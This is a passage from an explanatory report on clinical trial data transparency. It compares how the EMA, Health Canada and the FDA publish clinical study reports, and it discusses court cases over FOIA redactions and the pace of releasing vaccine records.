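Congress made registration a general requirement in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors must register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must normally post summary results within a year of collecting the data on the main outcome. Registration lets the public see that a trial exists even if its results are never published, and compare the outcomes a company promised to measure with the ones it reports. Rules that took effect in 2017 extended the results requirement to trials of products the FDA has not approved.

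*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent overall. Drug companies did much better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, which suggests that commercial secrecy is not the only reason results go unreported. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. The obligation is weak, since most trials miss the deadline, but the results that do get reported are a real gain.

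The law would have covered the unpublished Paxil trials had it existed when GSK ran them. It would have revealed less of what was hidden about Study 329 or Tamiflu, because it requires only summaries, and the evidence in those cases was in full reports and case report forms. It also excludes older trials of many drugs that people still take.

AllTrials, an international petition launched in 2013, calls for sponsors to register every trial and report its full methods and results. Goldacre and the *BMJ* were among its founders, so his compliance figures come from an interested party, though the website's records are public and anyone can repeat the count. According to *Putting GlaxoSmithKline to the test over paroxetine* (Doshi, 2013), GSK was the first major company to sign. It opened a website where researchers could apply for de-identified participant-level data, and by September 2013 it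 had approved five requests and rejected none. Other companies resisted, and AbbVie and InterMune went to court to block access to their trial data. The European Medicines Agency later began publishing clinical study reports itself.

Neither the 2007 law nor a company's voluntary website gives outsiders the FDA's files while the agency is still deciding, when a mistake is easiest to correct. The closest substitute is the material that the FDA releases for open meetings of its advisory committees. In 2005, outside researchers used such material to examine muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that an FDA committee had just favored. They found an excess of heart problems that the committee and the agency had missed, and the FDA did not approve the drug.

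## Publishing clinical study reports in Europe, Canada and the United States

A company that wants to sell a new drug in Europe, Canada and the United States usually sends all three regulators much the same clinical study reports, in an internationally agreed format. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates most new drugs for the European Union, aims to publish these reports within months of reaching its conclusions, and Health Canada runs a similar program. The FDA has published such reports for one drug. Because the documents are so alike, this difference comes from the regulators' laws, budgets and choices, not from what the reports contain.

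Regulators do not always agree about the same evidence. Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, looked at 15 new drugs that Health Canada had rejected or whose makers had withdrawn them from its review. The FDA approved seven of them, and it had similar information for at least four of the seven. Because Lexchin included only rejected or withdrawn drugs, the study does not measure how often regulators disagree overall. But it shows that experts can interpret the same trials differently, which is a reason to let more experts examine them.

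### How Europe's Policy 0070 works

In late 2010 EMA began releasing study reports on request. The Tamiflu reviewers asked early and in 2011 received 16 reports, totaling 25,453 pages, within four months. Later requests took longer and produced smaller batches, according to *Open data 5 years on*. Partly because of the Tamiflu dispute, EMA also decided to publish reports without waiting for a request. It adopted this plan, Policy 0070, in October 2014, applied it to new drug applications filed from January 2015, and posted the first reports in October 2016.

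According to its *Clinical data publication*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the study reports, the company's overview and summary of the clinical evidence, and three appendices: the trial protocol, a sample of the form investigators use to record a patient's data, and the statistical methods. It publishes them even if it refuses the drug or the company withdraws the application. EMA also planned a second phase, which would add participant-level data, but has not begun it.

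The publication process starts while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is still evaluating the drug. Under its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), EMA emails the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to respond. The company then marks its proposed redactions on a copy of each document. For a new drug, this copy is due no later than 30 days after EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on approval. EMA reviews the proposed redactions, the company sends a final version, and EMA posts it within 120 days of the committee's opinion.

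#### Commercial redactions

EMA treats information as commercially confidential if it is not already public and its release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The agency starts from the position that clinical data generally do not meet this test. According to a law firm's advice on Mondaq, the company must justify each proposed redaction in a table, explaining exactly how publication would harm the company. The FDA's definition of confidential commercial information has no such requirement.

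EMA decides which proposed redactions to accept. A company that disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to block publication of the disputed passages in the meantime. While that request is pending, EMA publishes the rest of the report with those passages redacted. One weakness is that EMA does not publish its assessments of the proposed redactions, so readers cannot check why it accepted a particular one.

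#### Protecting patients

The company must also make sure that nobody can identify the people in its trials. Removing names is not enough, since a 62-year-old woman from a small country might be the only such person in a trial. Under one common method, the company replaces her exact age with a range and her country with a continent until at least 11 people fit the description. The chance of picking out the right one is then at most 1 in 11, or about 0.09, a threshold that both EMA and Health Canada use. Canadian guidance sometimes lets the company count similar patients outside the trial toward the 11, so it can alter less of the data.

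EMA normally requires a company to anonymize, rather than delete, the case narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to individual patients. By default, the company must leave the adverse events visible. Summaries can hide details that appear in the narratives, as the coding of suicidal behavior in Study 329 showed. The company must also publish a report on how it anonymized the documents. EMA comments on the method but does not formally endorse it, so the company remains responsible for it.

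Anyone can read the documents after registering for an account and accepting the terms of use. EMA expects readers to include scientists, patients, journalists and curious members of the public.

### The PTC and MSD rulings

In January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how much a company must prove to keep a report confidential. PTC Therapeutics wanted EMA to withhold an entire clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. MSD wanted EMA to withhold toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies argued that EMA should presume all such reports confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, had agreed with them in 2019.

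The court rejected the presumption. It held that a company must identify particular passages and explain concretely how releasing them would harm its commercial interests, and that the risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. EMA had already removed some passages from the PTC report, and the court let it release the rest.

Both cases arose from requests under the EU's law on access to documents, so the court did not rule on Policy 0070. A company challenging proactive publication in court would still find it hard to revive the argument that whole reports are secret. Translarna, one of the drugs in Lexchin's comparison, is a good example of why outsiders might want to read such a report. EMA approved it, while its maker withdrew it from review in Canada.

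### What EMA released and who read it

In the first year of its program, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published 3,279 documents on 50 medicines, totaling 1,308,244 pages, according to its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, and EMA accepted 24 percent of them. Commercial redactions appeared on 134 pages, or about one page in 10,000.

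EMA rejected 216 of the proposed redactions because the company had not justified them sufficiently, and 172 because the information the company claimed as secret was already public (a proposal could fail for several reasons). Of the 109 redactions it allowed, 49 concerned matters such as a drug's composition or manufacture, 24 concerned laboratory methods, and 18 concerned plans for future development. Study reports therefore contain a few real business secrets, which EMA could remove without withholding the reports.

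The one-in-10,000 figure makes reports seem slightly more readable than they are, because it leaves out redactions that protect patients. Companies can also write their reports with publication in mind. A senior official at the drug company Janssen said that the safest way to protect confidential information is to leave it out of the report, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. Little is lost if companies only move a formula to the manufacturing section, but the advice could also lead them to describe their methods less fully.

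In the same year the website had more than 3,600 users, who downloaded documents over 80,000 times. These figures don't show whether anyone reanalyzed the data. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency*, a review of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production in cancer patients, provides better evidence of scientific value. It found that reports requested from EMA can reduce the bias from relying on published results. But EMA held reports for only a fraction of the trials, because it receives them only when a company includes a trial in an application.

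The program's main problem has been a shortage of staff and money. Even in the first year, EMA could not meet its original deadline of 60 days after the final decision on a drug. In December 2018 it suspended publication because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. According to an EMA timeline, the agency resumed publication for Covid-19 medicines in 2020 and for drugs with new active substances in September 2023. Since May 2025, publication has covered all new applications and major extensions of a drug's approved uses, except for generics, hybrids and biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs).

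The years of suspension left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, EMA had intended to publish the clinical data from all of them but changed its plan because of the volume. Years of files were left unpublished even though EMA had won the legal argument for openness.

### Canada's court order and its 2019 rules

Canada's parliament passed Vanessa's Law in 2014, after the death of a teenager who had taken a prescription drug. The law lets the health minister give confidential business information to certain people, including researchers, to protect or promote health. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, used it to ask for trial data on two influenza drugs and three human papillomavirus vaccines. When Health Canada said it would release the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, he refused and sued.

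The Federal Court ruled for Doshi in July 2018. Justice Grammond found it unreasonable for Health Canada to insist on secrecy as a matter of course under a law meant to increase transparency. He ordered the department to hand over the full study reports on all five products, along with the participant-level datasets (Doshi, 2018, in a *BMJ* blog post). That is more than EMA publishes about any drug. But the order helped only the researcher who had gone to court, and anyone who wanted data on another product would have had to apply separately.

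The government's 2019 rules opened the files to everyone. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019) contains both the rules and the reasons for them. Clinical information in a drug application now ceases to be confidential business information once Health Canada makes its final decision, whether it approves the drug or not. The minister may then publish the information without notifying the company or obtaining its consent. There are two exceptions:

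- information that the company did not use to support the application, such as early signs that the drug might treat some other disease;
- descriptions of tests or methods that only the company uses.

The second exception covers the description of a laboratory test but not the clinical results the company obtained with that test. Manufacturing information stays confidential wherever it appears in the file.

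Health Canada received 45 submissions when it consulted on the plan. Several drug companies wanted the rules to cover only future applications, while academics wanted past files opened too and the exceptions narrowed or dropped. Health Canada agreed to open past files, and it followed EMA's policy closely, as many companies had asked.

The procedure in Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) resembles the European one. The company has 60 days to submit its proposed redactions with reasons, and gets one more chance to justify any that officials reject. Health Canada makes the final decision and aims to publish within 120 days of starting the process. It will not release interim results from an ongoing trial if doing so could damage the trial, for instance by discouraging people from enrolling. It also leaves out individual patient records, because anonymizing them would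 take a lot of work and destroy much of their research value.

Users must agree not to sell the information or use it to support an application to market a drug anywhere in the world. This condition addresses the fear that a rival could download the reports of a company's expensive trials and file them with a foreign regulator. Its value depends on enforcement, but a foreign regulator could easily recognize a trial that another company had run, and every published page carries a watermark.

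Canada started slowly. Health Canada published files on one drug and one device in the first five months, then on eight more drugs and three more devices in the next two months (Brennan, 2019, *Health Canada's Public Release of Drug, Device Clinical Data Picks Up Steam*). By November 2025 it had posted 166 records, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

At least one case suggests that Canadian data can change medical advice, though it predates the new rules. Navindra Persaud, a Toronto doctor, spent years getting unpublished trial data from Health Canada on Diclectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. In January 2019, a Canadian medical organization published a correction that criticized two earlier articles on the drug and, citing the new research, urged caution about recommendations for its use, according to WABE's *Canada’s Decision To Make Public More Clinical Trial Data*.

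### The FDA's one-drug pilot

In January 2018 Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, announced a pilot program to publish parts of the clinical study reports for newly approved drugs. The agency hoped to include up to nine drugs and post the main body of each report on their most important trials, along with the protocol and statistical plan. Participation was voluntary, and only Janssen took part, with its prostate cancer drug Erleada.

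The FDA ended the pilot in 2020 and turned to making its own review documents easier to use. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* reports that the agency then had no policy of sharing study reports and encouraged companies to disclose them voluntarily, because of the logistic challenges of sharing them itself. EMA's backlog shows that these challenges are real, but the pilot is weak evidence that publication cannot work in the United States. It offered companies little in return for giving up secrecy, so it mostly tested whether they would disclose voluntarily. In Europe, where disclosure was mandatory, EMA reported full compliance in the first year.

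The FDA released far less clinical data than its European and Canadian counterparts. Endpoints News' *FDA is much worse than its regulatory peers at proactively disclosing data* reports that EMA released data on 123 products between 2016 and April 2021, despite suspending most of its program for more than two of those years, and that Health Canada released data on 73 between 2019 and April 2021. The FDA released data on one, according to Pink Sheet's *US ‘Lags Behind’ EU & Canada On Clinical Data Transparency*, which covers the same study. These counts are a fair measure of access to the sponsor's evidence, but they understate what Americans can learn about a drug because they leave out the FDA's own reviews of approved drugs.

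| | EMA | Health Canada | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study reports published without a request | Since 2016, with interruptions | Since 2019 | One drug, in the pilot |
| Usual timing | Within 120 days of the scientific committee's opinion | About 120 days after the process starts, following the final decision | On request, when a generic copy is or could be approved |
| Drugs refused or withdrawn | Included | Included | On request, once the sponsor gives up or its appeals end |
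| Main test for commercial redactions | Harm to legitimate economic interests | One of two narrow exceptions | Whether companies customarily keep the information private |
| Full participant-level datasets | Not published | Not published, but the court ordered their release to Doshi | Not published |

### The case for release without a new statute

Law professors Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argue in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* that the FDA could become more transparent than the European and Canadian regulators without help from Congress. They want it to release all safety and efficacy data on drugs and vaccines, with minimal redactions, at approval or very soon after. Some steps in their argument are stronger than others.

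They first claim that outside researchers catch problems the FDA misses. Besides Vioxx and Paxil, they cite fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid that the FDA allowed doctors to prescribe only under a special safety program. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University obtained internal FDA data on the program and showed that many patients were getting the drug despite an unacceptable risk of addiction and overdose. After press coverage and attention from Congress, the FDA tightened the rules. This is good evidence for the claim, although the data concerned the oversight of a drug already on the market, not the trials behind its approval.

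They argue that the Freedom of Information Act is inadequate for data transparency. A researcher has to know what to request and then wait, often for years after a drug's approval, while doctors go on prescribing it. The act also doesn't let the FDA attach conditions to a release, so the agency can only make a sensitive file public or withhold it, and it has good reason to withhold it.

Morten and Kapczynski's central legal argument is that no federal statute prohibits the FDA from publishing trial data on its own initiative. Like Daval and Kesselheim, they think the main obstacles are the FDA's own regulations and its interpretation of the statutes, both of which the agency can change.

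The weak point is again that Congress may not have given the FDA the power to authorize these releases by regulation. A company could argue that Congress decided against earlier release when it set the 1984 timetable for full safety and effectiveness data. The FDA could reply that a deadline for disclosure does not prohibit earlier disclosure. That is probably the better reading of the words alone, but a court might well ask why Congress set a timetable if the agency could release the data sooner.

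Canada avoided this problem because its parliament had expressly let the government decide by regulation when business information stops being confidential.

Morten and Kapczynski also argue that publication should not hurt drug innovation and may improve it, and that under property law the government would not owe companies compensation. Data exclusivity supports their case because it binds even rivals who have read a sponsor's trial reports in full. Rivals could still learn which research paths failed, and companies value that knowledge. But this would partly benefit patients, because fewer people would enroll in trials that repeat a failure.

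#### Data use agreements

For the most sensitive data, such as participant-level records, Morten and Kapczynski propose that the FDA require a data use agreement, a contract that sets conditions on a researcher's access. The researcher might promise not to identify patients, pass on the files or use them commercially. The FDA would give health researchers priority over companies. These agreements would let the agency share records that it could not safely post on a website.

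The Tamiflu and Doshi disputes, in which researchers refused to sign confidentiality agreements, show how such contracts can go wrong. A general duty of confidentiality may prevent a researcher from reporting that a drug is dangerous, while a ban on identifying patients does not. Any FDA agreement would therefore need to guarantee the right to publish findings. The agency would also have to decide who counts as a researcher, and it might be tempted to favor people unlikely to embarrass it. If someone leaked the data, the FDA could punish the leaker under the contract but could not make the data private again.

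These drawbacks are a good reason to reserve the agreements for participant-level data and publish study reports openly, as Europe and Canada do. Morten and Kapczynski themselves warn that releasing data achieves little unless somebody has the skill and money to analyze them. Medicine has many publicly funded researchers who can do this work, though Morten and Kapczynski think the work may need more public funding as more data become available.

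The practical objection is cost, which the FDA could reduce by following the other two regulators. EMA and Health Canada are testing an arrangement in which one of them reviews the redactions for a drug and both publish the result. The FDA could start with reports that EMA has already posted. A sponsor would struggle to argue that such a report is confidential, since the FDA's definition excludes information that its owner has disclosed to the public.

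### The 32 reforms and the 2026 roadmap

Irene Ulrich and Peter Lurie, whose 32 proposed reforms extend well beyond trial data, agree that the FDA can do most of this work itself. Of the 27 reforms that CSPI classifies, three need only a change in the agency's internal norms, ten need a change of policy, and 14 need a new regulation. None definitively requires Congress to act, though 16 might benefit from clarification by Congress. Ulrich and Lurie's priorities include routinely acknowledging that a company has filed an application, and publishing more of the documents that people are already entitled to request under FOIA.

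Ulrich and Lurie also point out that the FDA is more open about some other products it reviews before sale, including certain food additives and tobacco products that companies want to market as less harmful. Congress required some disclosure in those areas, and the agency managed it. This weakens the claim that openness during a review is unworkable, but it suggests that the FDA discloses information more readily when Congress requires it.

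In October 2026 the FDA issued a plan for the coming fiscal year, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), in which its acting chief of staff, Lowell Zeta, promised to maximize disclosure while maintaining intellectual property protections. The agency intends to publish clinical study reports for approved applications and to pilot wider release of clinical datasets, according to Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*.

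If the FDA carries this out for most new drugs, it will close much of the gap with Europe and Canada. But the FDA has only stated an intention, which is not binding. It would probably have to amend its disclosure regulation, and defend the change in court, to publish full reports at approval over a sponsor's objection. If it relies on consent instead, it risks the same result as the 2018 pilot. The plan for study reports is also narrower than the European and Canadian programs because it covers only approved applications, so it would not have made the reports on Paxil for teenagers public.

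## Two lawsuits over trial data for Exondys 51 and Pfizer's Covid vaccine

Until the FDA carries out its plan to publish study reports, an outsider who wants one has to request it under FOIA and sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, sued for the trial data behind Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. He received about 45,000 pages but lost his challenge to the FDA's redactions. A nonprofit group sued for the file on Pfizer's Covid vaccine and won an order that made the FDA release it more than a hundred times faster than the agency had proposed.

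### How the test for "confidential" changed

Exemption 4 covers a company's commercial information only if it is "confidential", a word that FOIA does not define. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington set a test that many other courts adopted, as Judge Jesse Furman (2020) explained in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration*. Information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. The first ground did little to help drug companies because their filings are compulsory, so disputes over drug files tended to concern how much a release would help competitors.

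The Supreme Court rejected this test in June 2019, in a case over records sought by the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper. The paper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in from food stamps. The department lost in the trial court and did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The grocers won 6–3, with Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissenting in part (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019)). Under the ruling, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

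A company can meet this test largely by citing its own practices, such as using passwords and nondisclosure agreements. The FDA's 1974 rules promise secrecy, which helps the company show an assurance of privacy.

Congress had meanwhile added a second requirement for withholding records in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, responding to complaints that agencies were overusing the exemptions. For requests made after June 30, 2016, an agency can withhold a record covered by an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not consider this amendment in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request was older.

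That left open which interest Exemption 4 protects. A federal court in California decided that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, every release of a confidential record does harm, so the 2016 amendment changes nothing. A court in Washington decided that it protects the company's economic or business interests, so an agency has to explain how a release would damage them. The question first reached a federal appeals court in Seife's case.

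### The disputed approval of Exondys 51

Exondys 51 (eteplirsen) treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which affects 9,000 to 12,000 boys and young men in the United States. They lack dystrophin, a protein that strengthens muscle fibers, because a mutation keeps their cells from reading the gene for it correctly. The drug makes cells skip one segment of the gene, exon 51, so they can read the rest and make a shorter protein that still works. This could help the roughly 13 percent of patients who have a suitable mutation.

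Sarepta Therapeutics based its application for Exondys 51 mainly on two studies of the same twelve patients. The first compared the drug with a placebo for 28 weeks, and in the second every patient took the drug. Sarepta measured how far patients could walk in six minutes and how much dystrophin their muscles contained. The dystrophin level was a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for a benefit the patient would notice. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint when a disease is serious and the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatment.

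Reviewers in five FDA offices unanimously recommended rejecting Exondys 51 because of deficiencies in the studies. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug center, overruled them. One of the office directors appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who sided with Woodcock. The FDA had received thousands of emails and calls urging it to approve the drug, and did so in September 2016. According to Furman's opinion, FDA scientists accused Sarepta of scientific impropriety and ethical misconduct, and one senior reviewer quit in protest. The European Medicines Agency later refused to approve the drug.

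This was an unusually good case for outside scrutiny. The people who knew the evidence best disagreed about it, and the trial had only twelve patients, so a few patients' results could change the conclusion.

### The 45,000 pages and the redactions

Seife filed his request in December 2016 and sued in May 2017, after the FDA refused to give the request priority. The two sides agreed on a schedule, and the agency released about 45,000 pages between July and December 2017. Before the release, Sarepta proposed redactions to the two clinical study reports. The FDA rejected a few and accepted the rest, relying on the company's statement that disclosure would cause it competitive harm.

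Furman found that the original redactions were "riddled with errors" and ordered Sarepta to check them again, which led to the release of some information that was already public. The errors give reason to doubt that the FDA had examined the company's proposals closely. The EMA, by contrast, rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in the first year of its program.

Four kinds of redaction remained in dispute. Ian Estepan, Sarepta's chief of staff, described in a sworn statement how a rival could exploit the information hidden by each.

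| Redacted material | What a rival could do with it, according to Sarepta |
|---|---|
| Study procedures, such as dosing methods and the timing of tests | Copy the design of the studies or modify it selectively |
| Study results, such as tables of statistical analysis | Build a comparison dataset like the one that had cost Sarepta years and millions of dollars |
| Exploratory endpoints | Learn what Sarepta might measure in future trials |
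| Unrelated adverse events | See how Sarepta had analyzed the events |

The company also showed that it had competitors. At least three other manufacturers were working on drugs of a similar type for the disease, and 27 possible treatments were in clinical development. Estepan's background was in healthcare investing, not science or medicine, and Seife argued that the court should disregard his statement. The courts accepted it because he followed the field closely and consulted technical staff. The FDA official who testified about competitive harm cited Estepan's account in reaching the same conclusion, so the government added little independent evidence.

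### Why Seife won the legal point and lost the case

Furman ruled for the FDA in 2020. He held that the law prohibited disclosure of the study procedures, so the agency did not have to show foreseeable harm. The prohibition he relied on was the FDA's own 1974 promise, which the agency had made voluntarily but which had the force of law because it was a regulation. Rescinding that promise, as Daval and Kesselheim propose, would remove this basis for withholding information without showing harm. For the other three kinds of redaction, Furman found that Sarepta had shown enough harm under either reading of Exemption 4.

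In *Seife v. FDA*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result in August 2022. Judge Chin's opinion (2022) rejected the FDA and Sarepta's position that the protected interest is confidentiality itself. Disclosure would always harm that interest, he reasoned, so Congress would have had no reason to add the harm requirement. He concluded that the law protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests. He also rejected Seife's proposal that an agency must show a measurable fall in the information's economic value, because nothing in the statute requires this.

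Chin then found that Sarepta had met the requirement. Estepan had described specific uses for the information in a highly competitive industry, and anything that helped a competitor would necessarily hurt Sarepta. Seife's main witness on this point was Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who later proposed the 32 transparency reforms. Lurie conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". He also wrote that rivals were "presumably" designing different drugs. Chin concluded that Lurie disputed only the amount of harm and that his hedged statements could not rebut Estepan's specific ones.

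According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the harm must exist but need not be substantial, which makes the requirement easy for a company to meet. The company also has an advantage over the requester because only the company knows what the redacted passages contain. An honest expert who has not seen those passages can hardly avoid hedging with words like "presumably".

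#### One redacted item

Researchers measure exploratory endpoints to generate ideas for later work, in addition to the main outcomes on which they judge a drug. Sarepta's remain redacted, but suppose one was the time a boy takes to stand up from the floor. A competitor that learned this could use the same measure in its own study without having to find it by trial and error, or guess what Sarepta planned to do next. Lurie thought endpoint data "unlikely to be commercially appealing". Even if few competitors would care, a slight advantage to one of them would be enough under Chin's reasoning.

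The same item could be important to a doctor or patient. When researchers measure many things in twelve people, some results will probably look good by chance. Readers need to know everything the researchers measured to judge whether the company singled out the flattering results. This kind of check exposed the selective reporting in Study 329.

A court applying FOIA cannot weigh these two interests against each other. Furman acknowledged that the data would help the public judge whether the FDA had followed the law, and Chin called the dispute inside the agency "concerning". But both held that the act contains no exception for public health. If there were one, a judge might still protect the name of a measure that Sarepta planned to use in its next trial, but would have more reason to release the results of measures the company had already tried.

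Seife might have lost even without the 2019 change in the law. Furman wrote that disclosure would cause Sarepta "substantial competitive injury", which is close to what the earlier test, from 1974, required. He relied partly on a 1982 ruling in which the court warned that a competitor could use a company's data in its own application. That concern is weaker now because data exclusivity restricts such use for a period. But Estepan's main concern was that rivals would learn from the studies, which they could do without filing Sarepta's data.

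Seife had also conceded on appeal that Exemption 4 covered the redacted passages. The Second Circuit's decision is therefore weak support for the idea that trial results are always confidential, and it binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

Later rulings suggest that the harm requirement matters most when an agency neglects it. When the group Freedom Watch sued for records on the antibiotic Levaquin, a judge declined to uphold the FDA's withholdings because the government had offered no evidence of foreseeable harm, according to LAW.co's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. The agency could still try again with better evidence. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), another court in August 2026 let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of two documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a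 climate-friendly beef label, finding that disclosure would foreseeably cause competitive harm.

### Pfizer's vaccine file and the 500-page month

The suit over Pfizer's vaccine was mainly about how quickly the FDA would release the data. Vaccines fall under the FDA's rule for biological products, which normally makes all safety and effectiveness data public at licensing. For a drug like Exondys 51, the FDA promises only a summary. The people who wanted the vaccine file therefore started from a much stronger position than Seife.

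The FDA licensed Pfizer's Covid vaccine on August 23, 2021. Four days later, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency, a nonprofit set up to publish Covid vaccine data, requested the file. It sued in September. Its lawyer, Aaron Siri, has represented prominent anti-vaccine activists and has spread misinformation about vaccines, according to KFF Health News' *RFK Jr.'s Purge of FOIA Staff at FDA*. The public's right to the data doesn't depend on his views, and researchers with no objection to vaccines could also use the file.

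The FDA offered to release about 12,000 pages in the first few months and 500 pages a month after that. Reports that the agency wanted until 2076 to release the data spread widely. *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021), from the fact-checking site Snopes, pointed out that the FDA had proposed a rate of release rather than a delay, though at that rate a file of more than 300,000 pages would take over 50 years. The FDA stressed in its *Defendant's Reply Brief in Advance of Scheduling Conference* (2021) that the case was about neither its approval of the vaccine nor vaccine mandates.

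The proposal was also normal. A federal judge in Washington later observed that 500 pages a month was within the range his court typically orders, even in cases of substantial public interest, according to the Department of Justice's *Child.'s Health Def. v. FDA* (2024). That pace may work for a few letters and memos, but it cannot work for a file the size of a marketing application, so a requester may get very little even where the rules allow all the data to be released.

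In January 2022, Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas set a different schedule in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022). He acknowledged the burden on the agency but called the request one of "paramount public importance". The FDA had to release the first 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 pages every 30 days. A revised schedule soon raised the rate to 80,000 pages for some months. At the 55,000-page rate, releasing the 450,000 pages the FDA had estimated would take about eight months, and releasing the 1.2 million pages it eventually counted would take a little under two years.

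| Pace | 450,000 pages | 1.2 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pages a month, as the FDA proposed | 75 years | 200 years |
| 55,000 pages a month, as Pittman first ordered | About 8 months | About 22 months |

Pittman's order gave the public far more pages much sooner, but the FDA could still redact everything exempt from disclosure. The faster schedule applied only to the Pfizer vaccine file, so people requesting other files still faced the usual pace. A win for Seife on the redactions could have helped later requesters seeking other drug files.

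### More pages and later orders

The FDA's page estimate was far too low. In an April 2023 brief, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency (2023) accused the agency of having long known the real page count and complained that the order of release made the partial files hard to use. The FDA made its last release under the original schedule in November 2023.

By then the group had brought a second suit, for the files on Moderna's vaccine for adults and Pfizer's for children aged 12 to 15. The FDA proposed releasing them over at least 23.5 years. In May 2023 the Texas district court gave it until mid-2025. Pittman wrote that the resources an agency devotes to FOIA do not determine how far a person's rights extend.

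In 2024 the group learned that the FDA had not released its file of about a million pages on the vaccine's emergency authorization, which came before full approval. The agency said the file was for a separate application outside the original request. Pittman disagreed in December 2024, because the FDA itself had announced that the later application built on the emergency data. In *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2024), he ordered the agency to release the file by June 30, 2025.

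The FDA asked Pittman to suspend that order indefinitely. It said that the vaccine division's records office had ten people before the litigation, and that 14 new employees each needed two years of training. In *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Pittman refused and accused the agency of having tried to hide the file, but he agreed that it had worked diligently to comply with his earlier orders. The FDA had not appealed any of those orders, though it complained about them in other courts.

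By January 2025 the group had received roughly 4.5 million pages from the two suits, which it posts on its website. Neither Pittman's orders nor KFF Health News' account of the litigation mentions readers discovering anything in the files about the vaccine's safety or effectiveness. Neither source set out to review the files, so they may still contain such a discovery. The number of pages is a poor measure of what the public gained. The researchers who reanalyzed Study 329 struggled with the case forms of a single trial. A vaccine file released in monthly batches would require a larger team, and getting the most important study reports first would help.

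### Who pays for speed

According to ASCP's *FDA Asks Federal Judge To Throw Out Public Records Lawsuit* (2024), a summary of a Reuters report, the FDA said it had spent more than $3.5 million to produce over a million documents. KFF Health News reports that ten contractors alone cost $3.5 million and that the agency also hired about a dozen workers. This is a modest sum for a vaccine that the government urged hundreds of millions of people to take.

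The greater burden falls on other people who want records. One worker told KFF Health News that staff handling lawsuits in the vaccine division worked almost exclusively on Siri's cases. In its mass layoffs in 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services spared at least some of those staff but fired staff who released vaccine records without waiting for requests. KFF did not name the current and former employees who gave this account. A department spokesperson called the claims "untrue and unfounded" but said that the reorganization had also affected staff on the vaccine cases.

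Court rulings provide firmer evidence of the delays. In July 2025 a judge in Washington gave the FDA six more months before it had to deal with a request for records on Covid vaccine safety studies, according to the Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025). The judge cited the staff cuts and the Texas orders, won by another requester of vaccine records, which covered about 5.7 million pages and required as many as 180,000 a month.

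By March 2026 the total had grown to about 9.1 million pages, according to *Court opinions issued Mar. 23, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026), a post on the website FOIA Advisor. The post describes a ruling that granted part of the FDA's request to postpone a suit by the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group that Siri has also represented. *Court opinions issued Feb. 5 & 6, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) describes an earlier ruling that paused one of the group's suits for 18 months.

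A faster schedule for one request will keep causing such delays unless the FDA gets more staff or reduces the work each request takes. Routine publication on the European or Canadian model would shift some of that work to companies. For now, requesters are still waiting. On October 23, 2026, a judge extended the pause in the Informed Consent Action Network's suit for FDA records on whooping cough by another six months, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

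## Publishing the FDA's rejection letters
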